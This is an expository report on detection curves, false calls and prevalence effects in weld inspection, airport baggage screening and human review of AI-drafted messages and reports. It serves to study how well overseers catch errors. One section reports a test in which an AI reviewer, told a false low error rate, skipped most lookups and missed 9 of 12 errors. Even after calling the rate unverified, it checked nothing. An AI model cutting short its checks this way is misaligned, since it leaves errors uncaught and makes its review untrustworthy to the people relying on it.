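Here μ is the typical threshold. The term τ is positive for a crack that is harder to see than its depth suggests and negative for an easier one. Similarly, δ is negative for a skilled inspector and positive for a less skilled one. The term γ accounts for particular pairings of inspector and crack, such as a good inspector who has trouble with one kind of crack. The term ε is the remaining variation between viewings of the same crack by the same person. The terms τ, δ and γ are *random effects*, meaning that the model treats the cracks, inspectors and pairings in the trial as draws from larger populations and estimates how widely those populations vary.

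All the terms are in microns of crack depth (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), so they can be compared directly. Xia and colleagues estimated the model by Bayesian methods, which start from broad assumptions about each quantity and update them with the data. They estimated the typical threshold μ at 33.41 microns, with a 95% interval from 26.95 to 42.47. The table gives the standard deviation of each of the other terms. The last column, calculated from these estimates, gives each squared standard deviation as a share of the total of the squares.

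| Source of variation | Estimate, microns | 95% interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between flaws (τ) | 14.85 | 11.34 to 20.23 | 90.9% |
| Between inspectors (δ) | 4.12 | 1.64 to 16.05 | 7.0% |
| Between flaw-inspector pairings (γ) | 0.78 | 0.04 to 2.37 | 0.3% |
| Between repeat viewings (ε) | 2.09 | 1.17 to 3.57 | 1.8% |

Differences between cracks of equal depth account for about 91% of the variation. Repeat viewings add very little, so an inspector who missed a crack one week usually missed it again the next.

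A steep curve and a gentle one can therefore describe the same trial. For one typical crack and one typical inspector, the only remaining variation is the 2.09 microns between viewings, and the a90 is 33.41 + 1.28 × 2.09, or about 36 microns. For a crack and an inspector picked at random, all four sources count. Their combined standard deviation is the square root of the summed squares, 15.57 microns, and the a90 is 33.41 + 1.28 × 15.57, or about 53 microns. (The figure 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 10% of a bell curve above it. These sizes, like the calculations that follow, come from the central estimates alone and carry no margin for uncertainty.)

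An engineer who applied the first curve to all cracks would badly overstate how well the inspection detects them. The average curve slopes gently because some cracks are much harder to detect than others at the same depth, while the inspectors are quite consistent about each crack.

#### What the flaw effect contains

The flaw term covers everything about a crack except its depth. Cracks were harder to see when they were narrow, under thick metal, or on the irregular surface of the weld, where the background camouflaged them.

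The 91% is therefore specific to this set of cracks. The researchers deliberately varied the cracks' width, orientation and location, and a trial with 105 nearly identical cracks would have produced a much smaller flaw effect. The share also depends on the variable on the horizontal axis, which here is crack depth. If the model had also included width and weld thickness, it would have explained some of the remaining difference between cracks. Xia and colleagues suggest such a model as future work, since simulation makes it practical to vary several features at once.

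Likewise, a large flaw effect in a trial of planted errors would indicate that severity, or whatever else was on the horizontal axis, failed to capture what made errors hard for reviewers to notice. A better measure of salience might shrink the effect, but training alone would not.

#### How much the inspectors matter

The inspectors' 7% of the variance can decide whether an individual crack is found. The best estimates put the thresholds of inspectors 1 and 4 about 6 microns apart. Suppose a crack is 45 microns deep and its threshold is 10 microns higher than usual. An inspector who is 3 microns better than average has a threshold of about 40 microns for this crack and finds it 99% of the time, while one who is 3 microns worse has a threshold of about 46 microns and finds it 25% of the time.

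The gap is smaller across all cracks. At a depth of 53 microns, where the average inspector finds 90% of cracks, the better of these two would find about 94% and the worse about 87%, because most cracks at that depth are either very easy or very hard for both to find.

Two of the five inspectors were inexperienced and did worse than the others. But five people are too few to show how much inspectors in general differ, so the interval in the table is wide. At its upper end, 16.05 microns, inspectors would vary as much as cracks do. More viewings by the same five inspectors would not narrow the interval much.

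The trial was also limited because its simulated cracks had the simple shapes of manufactured notches rather than the ragged shapes of real damage. The model has no term for false calls, so readers cannot tell from it whether an inspector with a low threshold saw more cracks or was just more willing to report them.

### What a second inspector adds

If two inspectors each miss 10% of cracks at some depth, they will both miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if the second inspector's chance of missing a crack is the same whether or not the first missed it. That would not be true in the X-ray trial. The inspectors did not confer, but they looked at the same image of the same crack, so if one missed it, the other probably did too.

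In the model, two inspectors have different values of δ, γ and ε but share τ, the difficulty of the crack. The correlation between their thresholds is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 220.5/242.5, or about 0.91. Both inspectors miss the crack if both thresholds are greater than its depth. At about 53 microns, where each inspector alone finds 90% of cracks, the depth is 1.28 standard deviations above the average threshold. With bell-curve thresholds and this correlation, the chance that both inspectors miss the crack is 7.0%.

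The table extends the calculation to other arrangements.

| Who looks at the crack | All miss, if misses were independent | All miss, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector, once | 10% | 10% |
| One inspector, twice | 1% | 8.7% |
| Two inspectors, once each | 1% | 7.0% |
| Three inspectors, once each | 0.1% | 5.8% |

Out of 1,000 cracks of this depth, the first inspector misses 100, and a second inspector finds only 30 of those. A manager who expected the second inspector to find 90 would believe that 10 cracks remained, when the real number was 70.

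The least certain input to the 7% figure is the spread between inspectors, whose interval runs from 1.64 to 16.05 microns. With the other estimates unchanged, the lower end gives 8.2% and the upper end gives 3.0%, each at the depth where a randomly chosen inspector finds 90% of cracks. A second inspector may therefore help considerably more than the central estimate suggests, but even at 3.0% the pair misses three times as many cracks as it would if the inspectors' misses were independent.

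The numbers will be different for reviewers of AI output, and the pairing term could be larger. It was tiny in the X-ray trial, where all five people were looking for the same kind of faint line, but noticing an error in text can require specific knowledge. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a nurse misses, while the nurse may notice an instruction that the patient could not follow. If such differences are large, two reviewers with different backgrounds would miss fewer of the same errors than two with the same background.

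It may also be possible to reduce the difficulty that inspectors share. A tight crack can be invisible in an X-ray image when the beam meets it at the wrong angle, and then having a third person look at the same image helps little. An image from another angle might show the crack. Similarly, opening the source document might show a reviewer an error that they couldn't see in the AI's output alone.

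#### Why repeated looks are not new data

The same dependence affects the analysis of a trial. If four inspectors each examine the same 100 flaws, the trial produces 400 results, but they contain less information than one inspector's results on 400 different flaws. Xia and colleagues warn that treating repeated inspections as independent produces intervals that are too narrow, which makes the inspection's reliability look more certain than it is.

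Repeated viewings of the same crack can add little information about the overall share found. For cracks near 53 microns, the estimates imply that all ten viewings of one crack are about as informative as single viewings of 1.4 different cracks. Similarly, if ten reviewers each checked the same 30 planted errors, the 300 results would still leave considerable doubt about how many of the next 30 errors reviewers would catch.

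The extra inspectors are still worth having because a trial needs them to estimate how much inspectors vary. It also needs repeat viewings to tell an inspector's lapse from a fixed blind spot. To describe both flaws and inspectors, a trial needs many of each, because more of one can't make up for too few of the other.

### The average crack and the hard crack

An average of 90% at some depth could mean that inspectors find each crack nine times in ten. In the X-ray trial it meant something close to the opposite. At about 53 microns, the central estimates divide pairings of a crack with an inspector as follows:

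| Chance that this inspector finds this crack | Share of pairings |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 87% |
| Between 10% and 90% | 6% |
| 10% or less | 7% |

Very few cracks of that depth have a middling chance of being found. Most are almost certain to be found, and nearly all the misses come from a small group that the inspector would miss repeatedly.

*Quantile POD* is a way to report this variation. An ordinary curve gives the average detection probability at each size. A quantile curve gives a detection probability that most cracks of that size, such as 95%, meet or exceed. Xia and colleagues trace the term to a 2014 paper by Li and others, who argued that a low quantile may be more suitable than an average where safety is at stake. Xia and colleagues did not calculate quantile curves, but their estimates are enough to work out a rough version.

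| Requirement | Crack depth |
|---|---|
| Average chance of detection is 90% | 53 microns |
| At least a 90% chance for 90% of pairings | 56 microns |
| At least a 90% chance for 95% of pairings | 61 microns |
| At least a 90% chance for 99% of pairings | 72 microns |

The margin in a quantile curve allows for real differences between cracks, which remain however large the trial is, whereas the margin in a90/95 shrinks as the trial gets bigger. A careful report could include both, with a confidence bound on the quantile.

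Lewis and colleagues used the idea before it had its present name. In their 1978 analysis of the Air Force data, they drew a lower curve meant to lie below the detection probabilities of 95% of individual cracks, and they treated it as the confidence limit on POD. Berens and Hovey objected that POD is an average, so its confidence limit should show how precisely the trial had estimated that average. They accepted Lewis's more cautious curve as a description of the inspection but wanted it called something else.

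Whether a reviewer trial should report the average detection rate or results for the hard cases depends on the decision. A company estimating how many errors reach its customers each month needs the average, because only the total matters. A hospital deciding whether it can rely on staff to catch overdoses needs to know about the hard cases, because a 90% average isn't reassuring if the missed 10% are always the same kind of overdose.

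### Neural networks on the same curve

Software can take the inspector's place in a trial. If the specimens and analysis stay the same, the resulting curve can be compared with a human one. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) published what they believed to be the first direct comparison of this kind. It is an early experiment with a small image-recognition network, and is now interesting mostly for how it made the comparison.

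The researchers used ultrasound to scan a welded stainless steel pipe with three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. They extracted each crack's signal, then used software to scale the signals down and insert them elsewhere in the scan. These "virtual flaws" gave them 20,000 training images. They also copied sections without cracks to other places in the scan, so that the network could not succeed just by detecting edits. Anyone who plants errors in text needs a similar precaution, because a clumsy edit may stand out for reasons unrelated to the error.

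The test set had 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks. Three experienced inspectors from VTT, a Finnish research centre, marked the cracks they saw, and the network classified the same images.

| Who | Reported crack size | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Neural network | 0.9 mm | 0 |

By crack size alone, Inspector 2 was the best of the three people, but also made 917 false calls, more than four per image. With so many marks, some would land on cracks by luck. Inspector 3 made almost no false calls but needed larger cracks than the other two. However, in an earlier trial, which had usable results from eight people on an inspection course, the number of false calls was unrelated to how small a crack each person could find. The best of them could find 1 mm cracks with fewer than 20 false calls, so the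 gap between the network and a good human was smaller than the table suggests.

The network's 0.9 mm is the size of the smallest crack it found, whereas the human figures were estimated from fitted curves. The network found every crack in the test, so maximum likelihood had no misses from which to locate a curve. Virkkunen and colleagues added 30 artificial misses at a crack size of zero to everyone's results so that the calculation would converge, but for the network they still reported the smallest crack found. (The margin in the human figures is also unclear, because the paper's table labels the sizes a90/50 in its heading and a90/95 in its caption.) The test was too easy to show the crack size at which the network would begin to fail.

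The paper claims "superhuman performance", and the network did outperform the three inspectors on these images. But the 86 images with cracks all derived from three physical cracks, and so did the training images. If cracks vary as much as they did in the X-ray trial, we can learn very little about other cracks from these three, even with many computer-made copies. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an ASTM standard sets a minimum of 30 cracks, chiefly to capture natural variation. They did not expect the network to work on cracks in general.

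Such a network would likely be used alongside a human inspector. NTIAC notes that a method with many false calls can still serve as a first screen if a second method checks its reports, and Xia and colleagues describe systems in which software marks suspicious regions and an inspector makes the final decision. Separate curves for the software and the inspector would not show how well the pair performs. An inspector who looks only at the marked regions will miss every crack the software leaves unmarked. If the inspector looks at everything, the result depends on whether the two miss the same cracks.

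Human inspectors and the network may tend to miss the same flaws. Virkkunen and colleagues observed that one crack was difficult for both, mainly because its signal was weak for its size. One crack is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to estimate how often both miss a flaw by multiplying their miss rates. Testers would need to record both results for each flaw and count the flaws that neither found.

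## Airport baggage screening: rare threats and false alarms

Flaws were common in the inspection trials described so far, but airport screeners, who examine X-ray images of passengers' bags, hardly ever see a real bomb or gun. Psychologists have studied screeners and similar searchers for two decades and have found that people miss more targets when the targets are rare. The psychologists also routinely count false alarms, which were not recorded in some of the inspection trials.

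### Testing screeners at work

Real bombs are too rare for airports to measure how well screeners detect them, so many airports use *threat image projection* (TIP). Software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener sees the combined image during ordinary work and decides whether the bag needs a search. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was projected. Besides measuring detection, TIP shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would almost never get from real threats.

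The system records every response, and a screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats they find. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image-interpretation test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The average hit rate at the European airport in that study was 88%, and earlier studies had found about 80% to 90%.

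The same records show how hard each stored threat is to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated the miss rate for each threat image over a year, during which the system showed each image about 376 times on average. Few inspection trials collect so many results on one flaw. However, this measure of difficulty comes from the misses, so plotting detection against it would be circular. Three features that people can grade in advance also affect detection: the angle of the item, how much other objects cover it, and how cluttered or dense the bag is. They correspond closely to the salience of an error in text.

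Projected threats are useful only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and about a third were rated as flawed in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to spot such fakes could raise their hit rates without getting better at finding real weapons, and planted errors in live AI work could have the same weakness.

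Like a POD curve, a hit rate leaves out false alarms.

### The same screeners at two thresholds

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, measured both in a simulated test. Certified screeners viewed 128 images of bags, half of which contained one prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or homemade bomb. Half of these items came from the airport's training system, and the rest were new to the screeners.

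In two of the four blocks of images, the screeners decided as they would at a checkpoint. In the other two, they were to pass a bag only if they recognized every object in it as harmless. The table covers the 21 screeners who rejected more bags under the second instruction. (The other ten barely changed their behaviour.)

| Instruction | False alarms | Familiar items found | New items found |
|---|---|---|---|
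| Decide as at the checkpoint | 9% | 79% | 58% |
| Pass only if every object is harmless | 25% | 90% | 71% |

Screeners detected new items about 20 percentage points less often under either instruction. The type of item matters too. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, a study of a newer kind of X-ray machine, found that homemade bombs and items in a miscellaneous category were harder to detect than guns and knives, especially when the bag contained a laptop.

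Under the stricter instruction, screeners' detection of both familiar and new items rose by more than ten points without any training, but they also sent a quarter of the harmless bags for a search. The median time to clear a harmless bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds. Eye tracking showed that screeners looked at the threat about equally often under both instructions, which suggests that the extra hits came from a change in how they judged what they saw.

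If a trial had tested these screeners under only one instruction and reported only the items they found, nobody could have told how much of the result was due to their skill and how much to their caution.

### A model with sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that the screener sees some amount of evidence for a threat in every bag. Harmless bags and bags with a threat both vary in how suspicious they look, but those with a threat look more suspicious on average. The screener reports every bag whose evidence exceeds some threshold.

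*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold, measured here from the average harmless bag. (Many psychologists measure it from the midpoint between the two averages, which gives a value lower by half of d′.)

For a flaw or error of size *a*, the simplest version of the model is:

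POD(a) = Φ(d′(a) − c)

False-call rate = Φ(−c)

Here Φ is the bell-curve function F from the probit curve. Only the first formula includes the size of the error, because the second applies to sound items, which have no error.

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity to a particular kind of error is 2.93. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound items, the criterion c is 1.645, and the chance of catching the error is Φ(2.93 − 1.645) = Φ(1.285), or 90%. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object and wrongly flags only 1% of sound items, c rises to 2.326, and the chance falls to Φ(0.604), or 73%. Misses therefore rise from 10% to 27%, even though the reviewer's skill and the error are the same.

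#### How the detection curve fits in

Suppose sensitivity rises in a straight line with the logarithm of flaw size, so that d′(a) = α + β ln a. Then:

POD(a) = Φ(α + β ln a − c) = Φ((ln a − μ)/σ), where μ = (c − α)/β and σ = 1/β

This is the handbook's probit curve. The criterion appears only in μ, so when a reviewer demands more evidence, the curve shifts toward larger flaws but keeps the same steepness on the logarithmic scale. A fitted POD curve therefore describes one inspector, or one group, at one criterion.

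The shift can be large. If the inspectors behind the earlier probit curve, with an a50 of 1 mm and a σ of 0.69, cut their false calls from 5% to 1% of sound sites, a50 would rise to 1.6 mm and a90 from 2.4 to 3.9 mm. When an instrument gives a signal, engineers set a numerical threshold and write it down. In a hit/miss trial, the inspector sets the threshold by judgement, and the false calls are the only record of where it was.

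The model also accounts for the curve's floor. A flaw too small to produce any evidence has a d′ of zero, so its POD equals the false-call rate. The plain probit curve has no floor, and in the 1 mm example it drops below the 5% false-call rate for cracks smaller than about 0.32 mm.

#### Threats that vary in difficulty

Sterchi and colleagues found that the evidence does not vary equally among harmless bags and bags with a threat, as the formulas above assume it does. Under the checkpoint instruction, their screeners found 58% of new items with 9% false alarms. At 25% false alarms, they found 71%, while the equal-variation model predicts 81% when calculated from the group averages.

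In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision. Each confidence level acts as a separate threshold, so the ratings gave nine pairs of hit and false-alarm rates per person. After excluding two people, Sterchi and colleagues estimated that the evidence from harmless bags varied about 0.54 times as much as that from bags with a threat. They suggest that evidence from threats varies more because some threats are much harder to see than others, just as cracks of equal depth differed in the X-ray trial of welds.

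If s is that ratio, and d′ and c are in standard deviations of the harmless group, the formula becomes POD(a) = Φ(s(d′(a) − c)). The next table starts from 90% detection at a 5% false-call rate and shows detection at other false-call rates, first with equal variation (s = 1) and then with s = 0.55.

| False-call rate | Criterion c | Detection, equal variation | Detection, s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
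| 10% | 1.28 | 95% | 93% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 73% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 44% | 69% |

With s at 0.55, lowering the false-call rate to 1% reduces detection to 82%, rather than the 73% implied by the simple model. Sterchi and colleagues warn that the ratio may differ for other tasks, so 0.55 may not apply to reviewing AI-generated prose or code.

### What rarity does to searchers

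Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects on a noisy background. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to decide that no tool was there.

Some of these misses may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, notes that people who nearly always answer "no" can get into the habit of pressing that key too soon. But the effect also appears in trained staff doing tasks close to their own work.

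*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested new recruits on X-rays of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the recruits examined five sets of images, and threats were common only in the fourth. They found a larger share of the threats in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

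Individual kinds of threat can be rare even when threats as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an analysis of results from a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals. They also had less practice with the rarest items, so rarity in the current batch of bags may not explain the whole difference.

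#### A shift in the criterion

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of displays with one that had targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, participants used a stricter criterion for reporting them, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to 0.37). In this analysis, professionals were no less prone to the criterion shift than novices.

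The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Findings on sensitivity vary between studies. Sterchi and colleagues note that it fell along with prevalence in the 2013 study of new screeners.

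According to a leading account of the effect, people adopt a stricter criterion and also give up the search sooner. A searcher who stops early may never look at the target, in which case its size makes no difference. The stricter criterion moves the POD curve to the right, and stopping sooner lowers its ceiling.

The shift was also larger in studies where people learned after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues explain that most of this feedback confirms a correct "no", which keeps reminding people how rare targets are. In tests with road hazards and images of blood cells, the effect disappeared when people got no feedback.

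The tendency to miss rare targets can even reverse. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, they may widen a category as its members become rarer and begin to report items they would earlier have passed. Checking AI output involves both searching and classifying, and reviewers seldom hear about the errors they missed. As an AI system improves, its reviewers might therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors or start objecting to trivial matters. The screening studies alone are not enough to determine which is more likely.

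#### Attempted remedies

Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers have made people wait before answering, shown them half the display at a time, and used an eye tracker to point out areas they had not looked at, but none of these removed the effect. Video recording made people more accurate overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Adding a second searcher has given mixed results.

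In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when monetary rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward did.

Wolfe and colleagues tested seven manipulations in 2007, and only one improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted a long run of mostly empty displays with a short burst in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion for reporting a target would.

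Becker and colleagues tested a method similar to TIP. Students searched for a T among L-like shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers then scattered 50 extra displays, each with a T, among the ordinary ones and circled the T after the student answered. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A single burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

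The benefit depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that students paid more attention to shapes like that letter but did not inspect more of the display. Further tests suggested that the displays helped by making targets seem more common and that the feedback was not essential. A company that planted many wrong dates in its AI drafts might therefore train reviewers to look for wrong dates, with little benefit for other errors.

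Planted targets do not always improve on existing practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cancer images was no better than having two people read every image.

### Catch rates from trials with many planted errors

Planting an error in every second document produces many results quickly, but the trial may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. If errors are rare there, reviewers may require more evidence before they report one, and so miss more of them.

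The 2005 experiment gives a rough idea of how large the problem could be. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, which corresponds to a drop of 0.95 in the value inside Φ. The table applies the same drop to other catch rates.

| Catch rate when half the items have an error | Catch rate when 1% do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% |

The probability of detection falls most for errors of middling difficulty. On the 1 mm probit curve, the same drop would raise a50 to 1.9 mm and a90 from 2.4 to 4.7 mm. The trial's a90/95 would not account for this drop, because its margin covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited set of flaws.

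These numbers are only illustrations, because they come from people searching pictures for tools and rest on the assumption that rarity affects easy and hard errors equally. The drop could be smaller for reviewers who get no feedback. But a trial with errors in half of its documents cannot measure the drop, and a trial at the real rate would need many more documents. At a rate of 1%, reviewers would have to read 6,000 documents to meet the handbook's minimum of 60 flaws.

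Recording false calls in both the trial and ordinary work would help. If reviewers object to 5% of sound documents in the trial and 1% in ordinary work, their criterion has probably become stricter, and the model can be used to estimate their new catch rate. That estimate would be too high if they had also begun to stop reading early.

### Signal detection in the oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to people who supervise AI in high-risk settings. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective oversight, meaning oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. Langer and colleagues argue that this requires overseers to detect faulty outputs reliably and intervene effectively when they do. Signal detection theory addresses the detection part, and it separates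 an overseer's sensitivity from their criterion.

Low sensitivity and a strict criterion need different remedies. An overseer with low sensitivity can't tell good outputs from bad ones and may need training, more time or the source documents. An overseer with a strict criterion may notice that something looks wrong and let it pass anyway, perhaps because every objection delays the work. Better explanations of the AI's output would not help this overseer much, but different instructions might, as they did for two-thirds of Sterchi's screeners.

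Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfair outputs are harder to analyze because the analyst must know which outputs were faulty before counting hits and false alarms, and people may disagree about whether a loan rejection was unfair, while a date has a correct answer.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), a paper listed by TU Dresden, reports two earlier experiments that used signal detection theory to study how people check information extracted by an AI system. The first varied what participants learned before they began checking, and the second varied how the information appeared on the screen. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, which supports counting the instructions and the screen layout as part of the inspection system.

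#### Rival or completion

Mathematically, the POD curve is a special case of the signal detection model in which the criterion is fixed and sensitivity rises with size. It is still useful alongside the general model because many signal detection studies report a single sensitivity for a whole set of targets. That average depends on which targets the researchers chose, just as an overall catch rate does. A POD curve avoids this problem by giving the probability of detection at each size.

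The two approaches therefore complement each other. A useful study of reviewers would report their POD curve together with their false-call rate, or several curves, each for a different criterion. Confidence ratings are an easy way to get several curves from a single trial.

False calls are harder to count in text than in baggage screening, because a screener makes one decision per bag and a report has no obvious unit. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of objecting to each correct sentence, independently of the others. In a flawless report of 50 sentences, the chance of at least one false call is about 40%. The reviewer's false-call rate is therefore 1% or about 40%, depending on whether the analyst counts sentences or reports, and the calculated criterion and sensitivity also depend on that choice. Any comparison between reviewers has to use the same unit.

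### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Expectations about error rates can also affect software. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026) reports a test in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs by another AI system. Each brief gave nine figures, and at most one of them was wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

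The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each uncaught error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. It switched from none to all nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

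Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When the instructions gave the correct error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. The reviewer missed 9 of the 12 errors, leaving wrong figures in 22.5% of the briefs.

The reviewer missed errors because it looked up fewer lines. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Its standard for calling a figure wrong had not changed, so this was not the criterion shift that Caruso and colleagues describe in people. It was closer to giving up a search early, which would make a POD curve level off at a much lower probability.

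The test involved one model, and its instructions included explicit costs, so another AI reviewer might respond differently. Lijo adds that the results are not direct evidence about people, because the human searchers mostly learned how rare targets were by seeing few of them, whereas the model read a number in its instructions. Lijo also tried warning the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

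## People checking AI output: patient messages and code

Researchers have tested how well people find errors in drafted messages, medical summaries, radiology reports and code. The tests usually give catch rates for only a handful of errors or for broad kinds of error, which is not enough to draw a curve. Training can also change which errors an AI system makes and how easily people see them, a problem that does not arise with cracks.

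### Four errors in eighteen messages

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

| Error in the draft | What would reveal it |
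|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | The draft itself |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Current guidance |
| Urgent signs of a possible blood clot not recognized | The patient's message and medical knowledge |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | The patient's message and medical knowledge |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill within days. The second column is an interpretation of the errors, based on *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that distinguishes whether an overseer has access to a cue from whether they notice it.

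Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the catch rate for each error was between 25% and 35%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Five flagged the ketoacidosis, so physicians caught a potentially fatal error no more often than the others. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

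#### Why four points do not make a slope

The trial included four errors of differing severity, but it is far too small to show that doctors catch a deadly error no more often than a minor one, as a flat detection curve would imply.

The lowest and highest results were 5 out of 20 and 7 out of 20, with 95% intervals of about 11% to 47% and 18% to 57%. If the second error is more severe, a detection curve could rise from 11% to 57% or fall from 47% to 18% and stay within both intervals. A rough interval for the difference runs from 18 points lower for the second error to 38 points higher.

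In Biro and colleagues' study, the number of physicians who caught each of the four errors varied less than would be expected by chance alone. The most-caught error was caught by two more physicians than the least-caught one. If every physician had an independent one-third chance of catching each error, that gap would average about four.

More physicians would narrow the intervals. About 330 per error would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true catch rate of 25% from one of 35%. But the trial would still have only four errors, and they differ in much more than severity. Catch rates for equally severe errors could vary as much as those for equally deep cracks did in the X-ray trial. Even if catch rates had risen with severity across all four errors, chance alone would produce that order once in 24 trials.

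#### Sent without a single edit

For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unchanged. This could be the ceiling described earlier. If those physicians would have sent any draft unchanged, however bad the error, the catch rate could not exceed 55% to 65%. But they may instead have read the draft carefully and seen nothing wrong. Testing a draft with a blatant error, such as a reply addressed to a different patient, would help distinguish the two explanations.

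The other misses came from physicians who edited the draft but left the error in. Each error had 13 to 15 misses and 7 to 9 unedited messages, so four to eight physicians per error did this. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has found the error.

That matters for judging real use, where edits are easier to count than errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of them before sending. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians working in Dutch sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft 58% of the time, but used more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total. Rewriting most of a reply is a different task from approving it, so Biro's catch rates may not apply to real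 use.

The share of faulty drafts in ordinary work may also differ from the 22% in the simulation. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians' vigilance dropped because most drafts were sound. If errors are rarer there, physicians may miss a larger share of them, as people did with rare targets in the screening studies.

### Catch rates for other medical text

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published human catch rates to compare with those of AI reviewers. One set comes from twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in reports. Another comes from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians checked AI-written summaries for missing information.

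Two other sources cover errors in radiology reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* gives results by type of error for two residents (doctors in specialist training).

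| Who checked what | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians, AI-drafted messages | Four, of different kinds | 25% to 35% for each |
| Clinicians, AI-written summaries | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists, radiology reports | Missing words | 42% to 92%, average 61.8% |
| Senior radiologists, radiology reports | Mixed | 89.3% |
| Attending radiologists and residents, same reports | Mixed | 80.0% |
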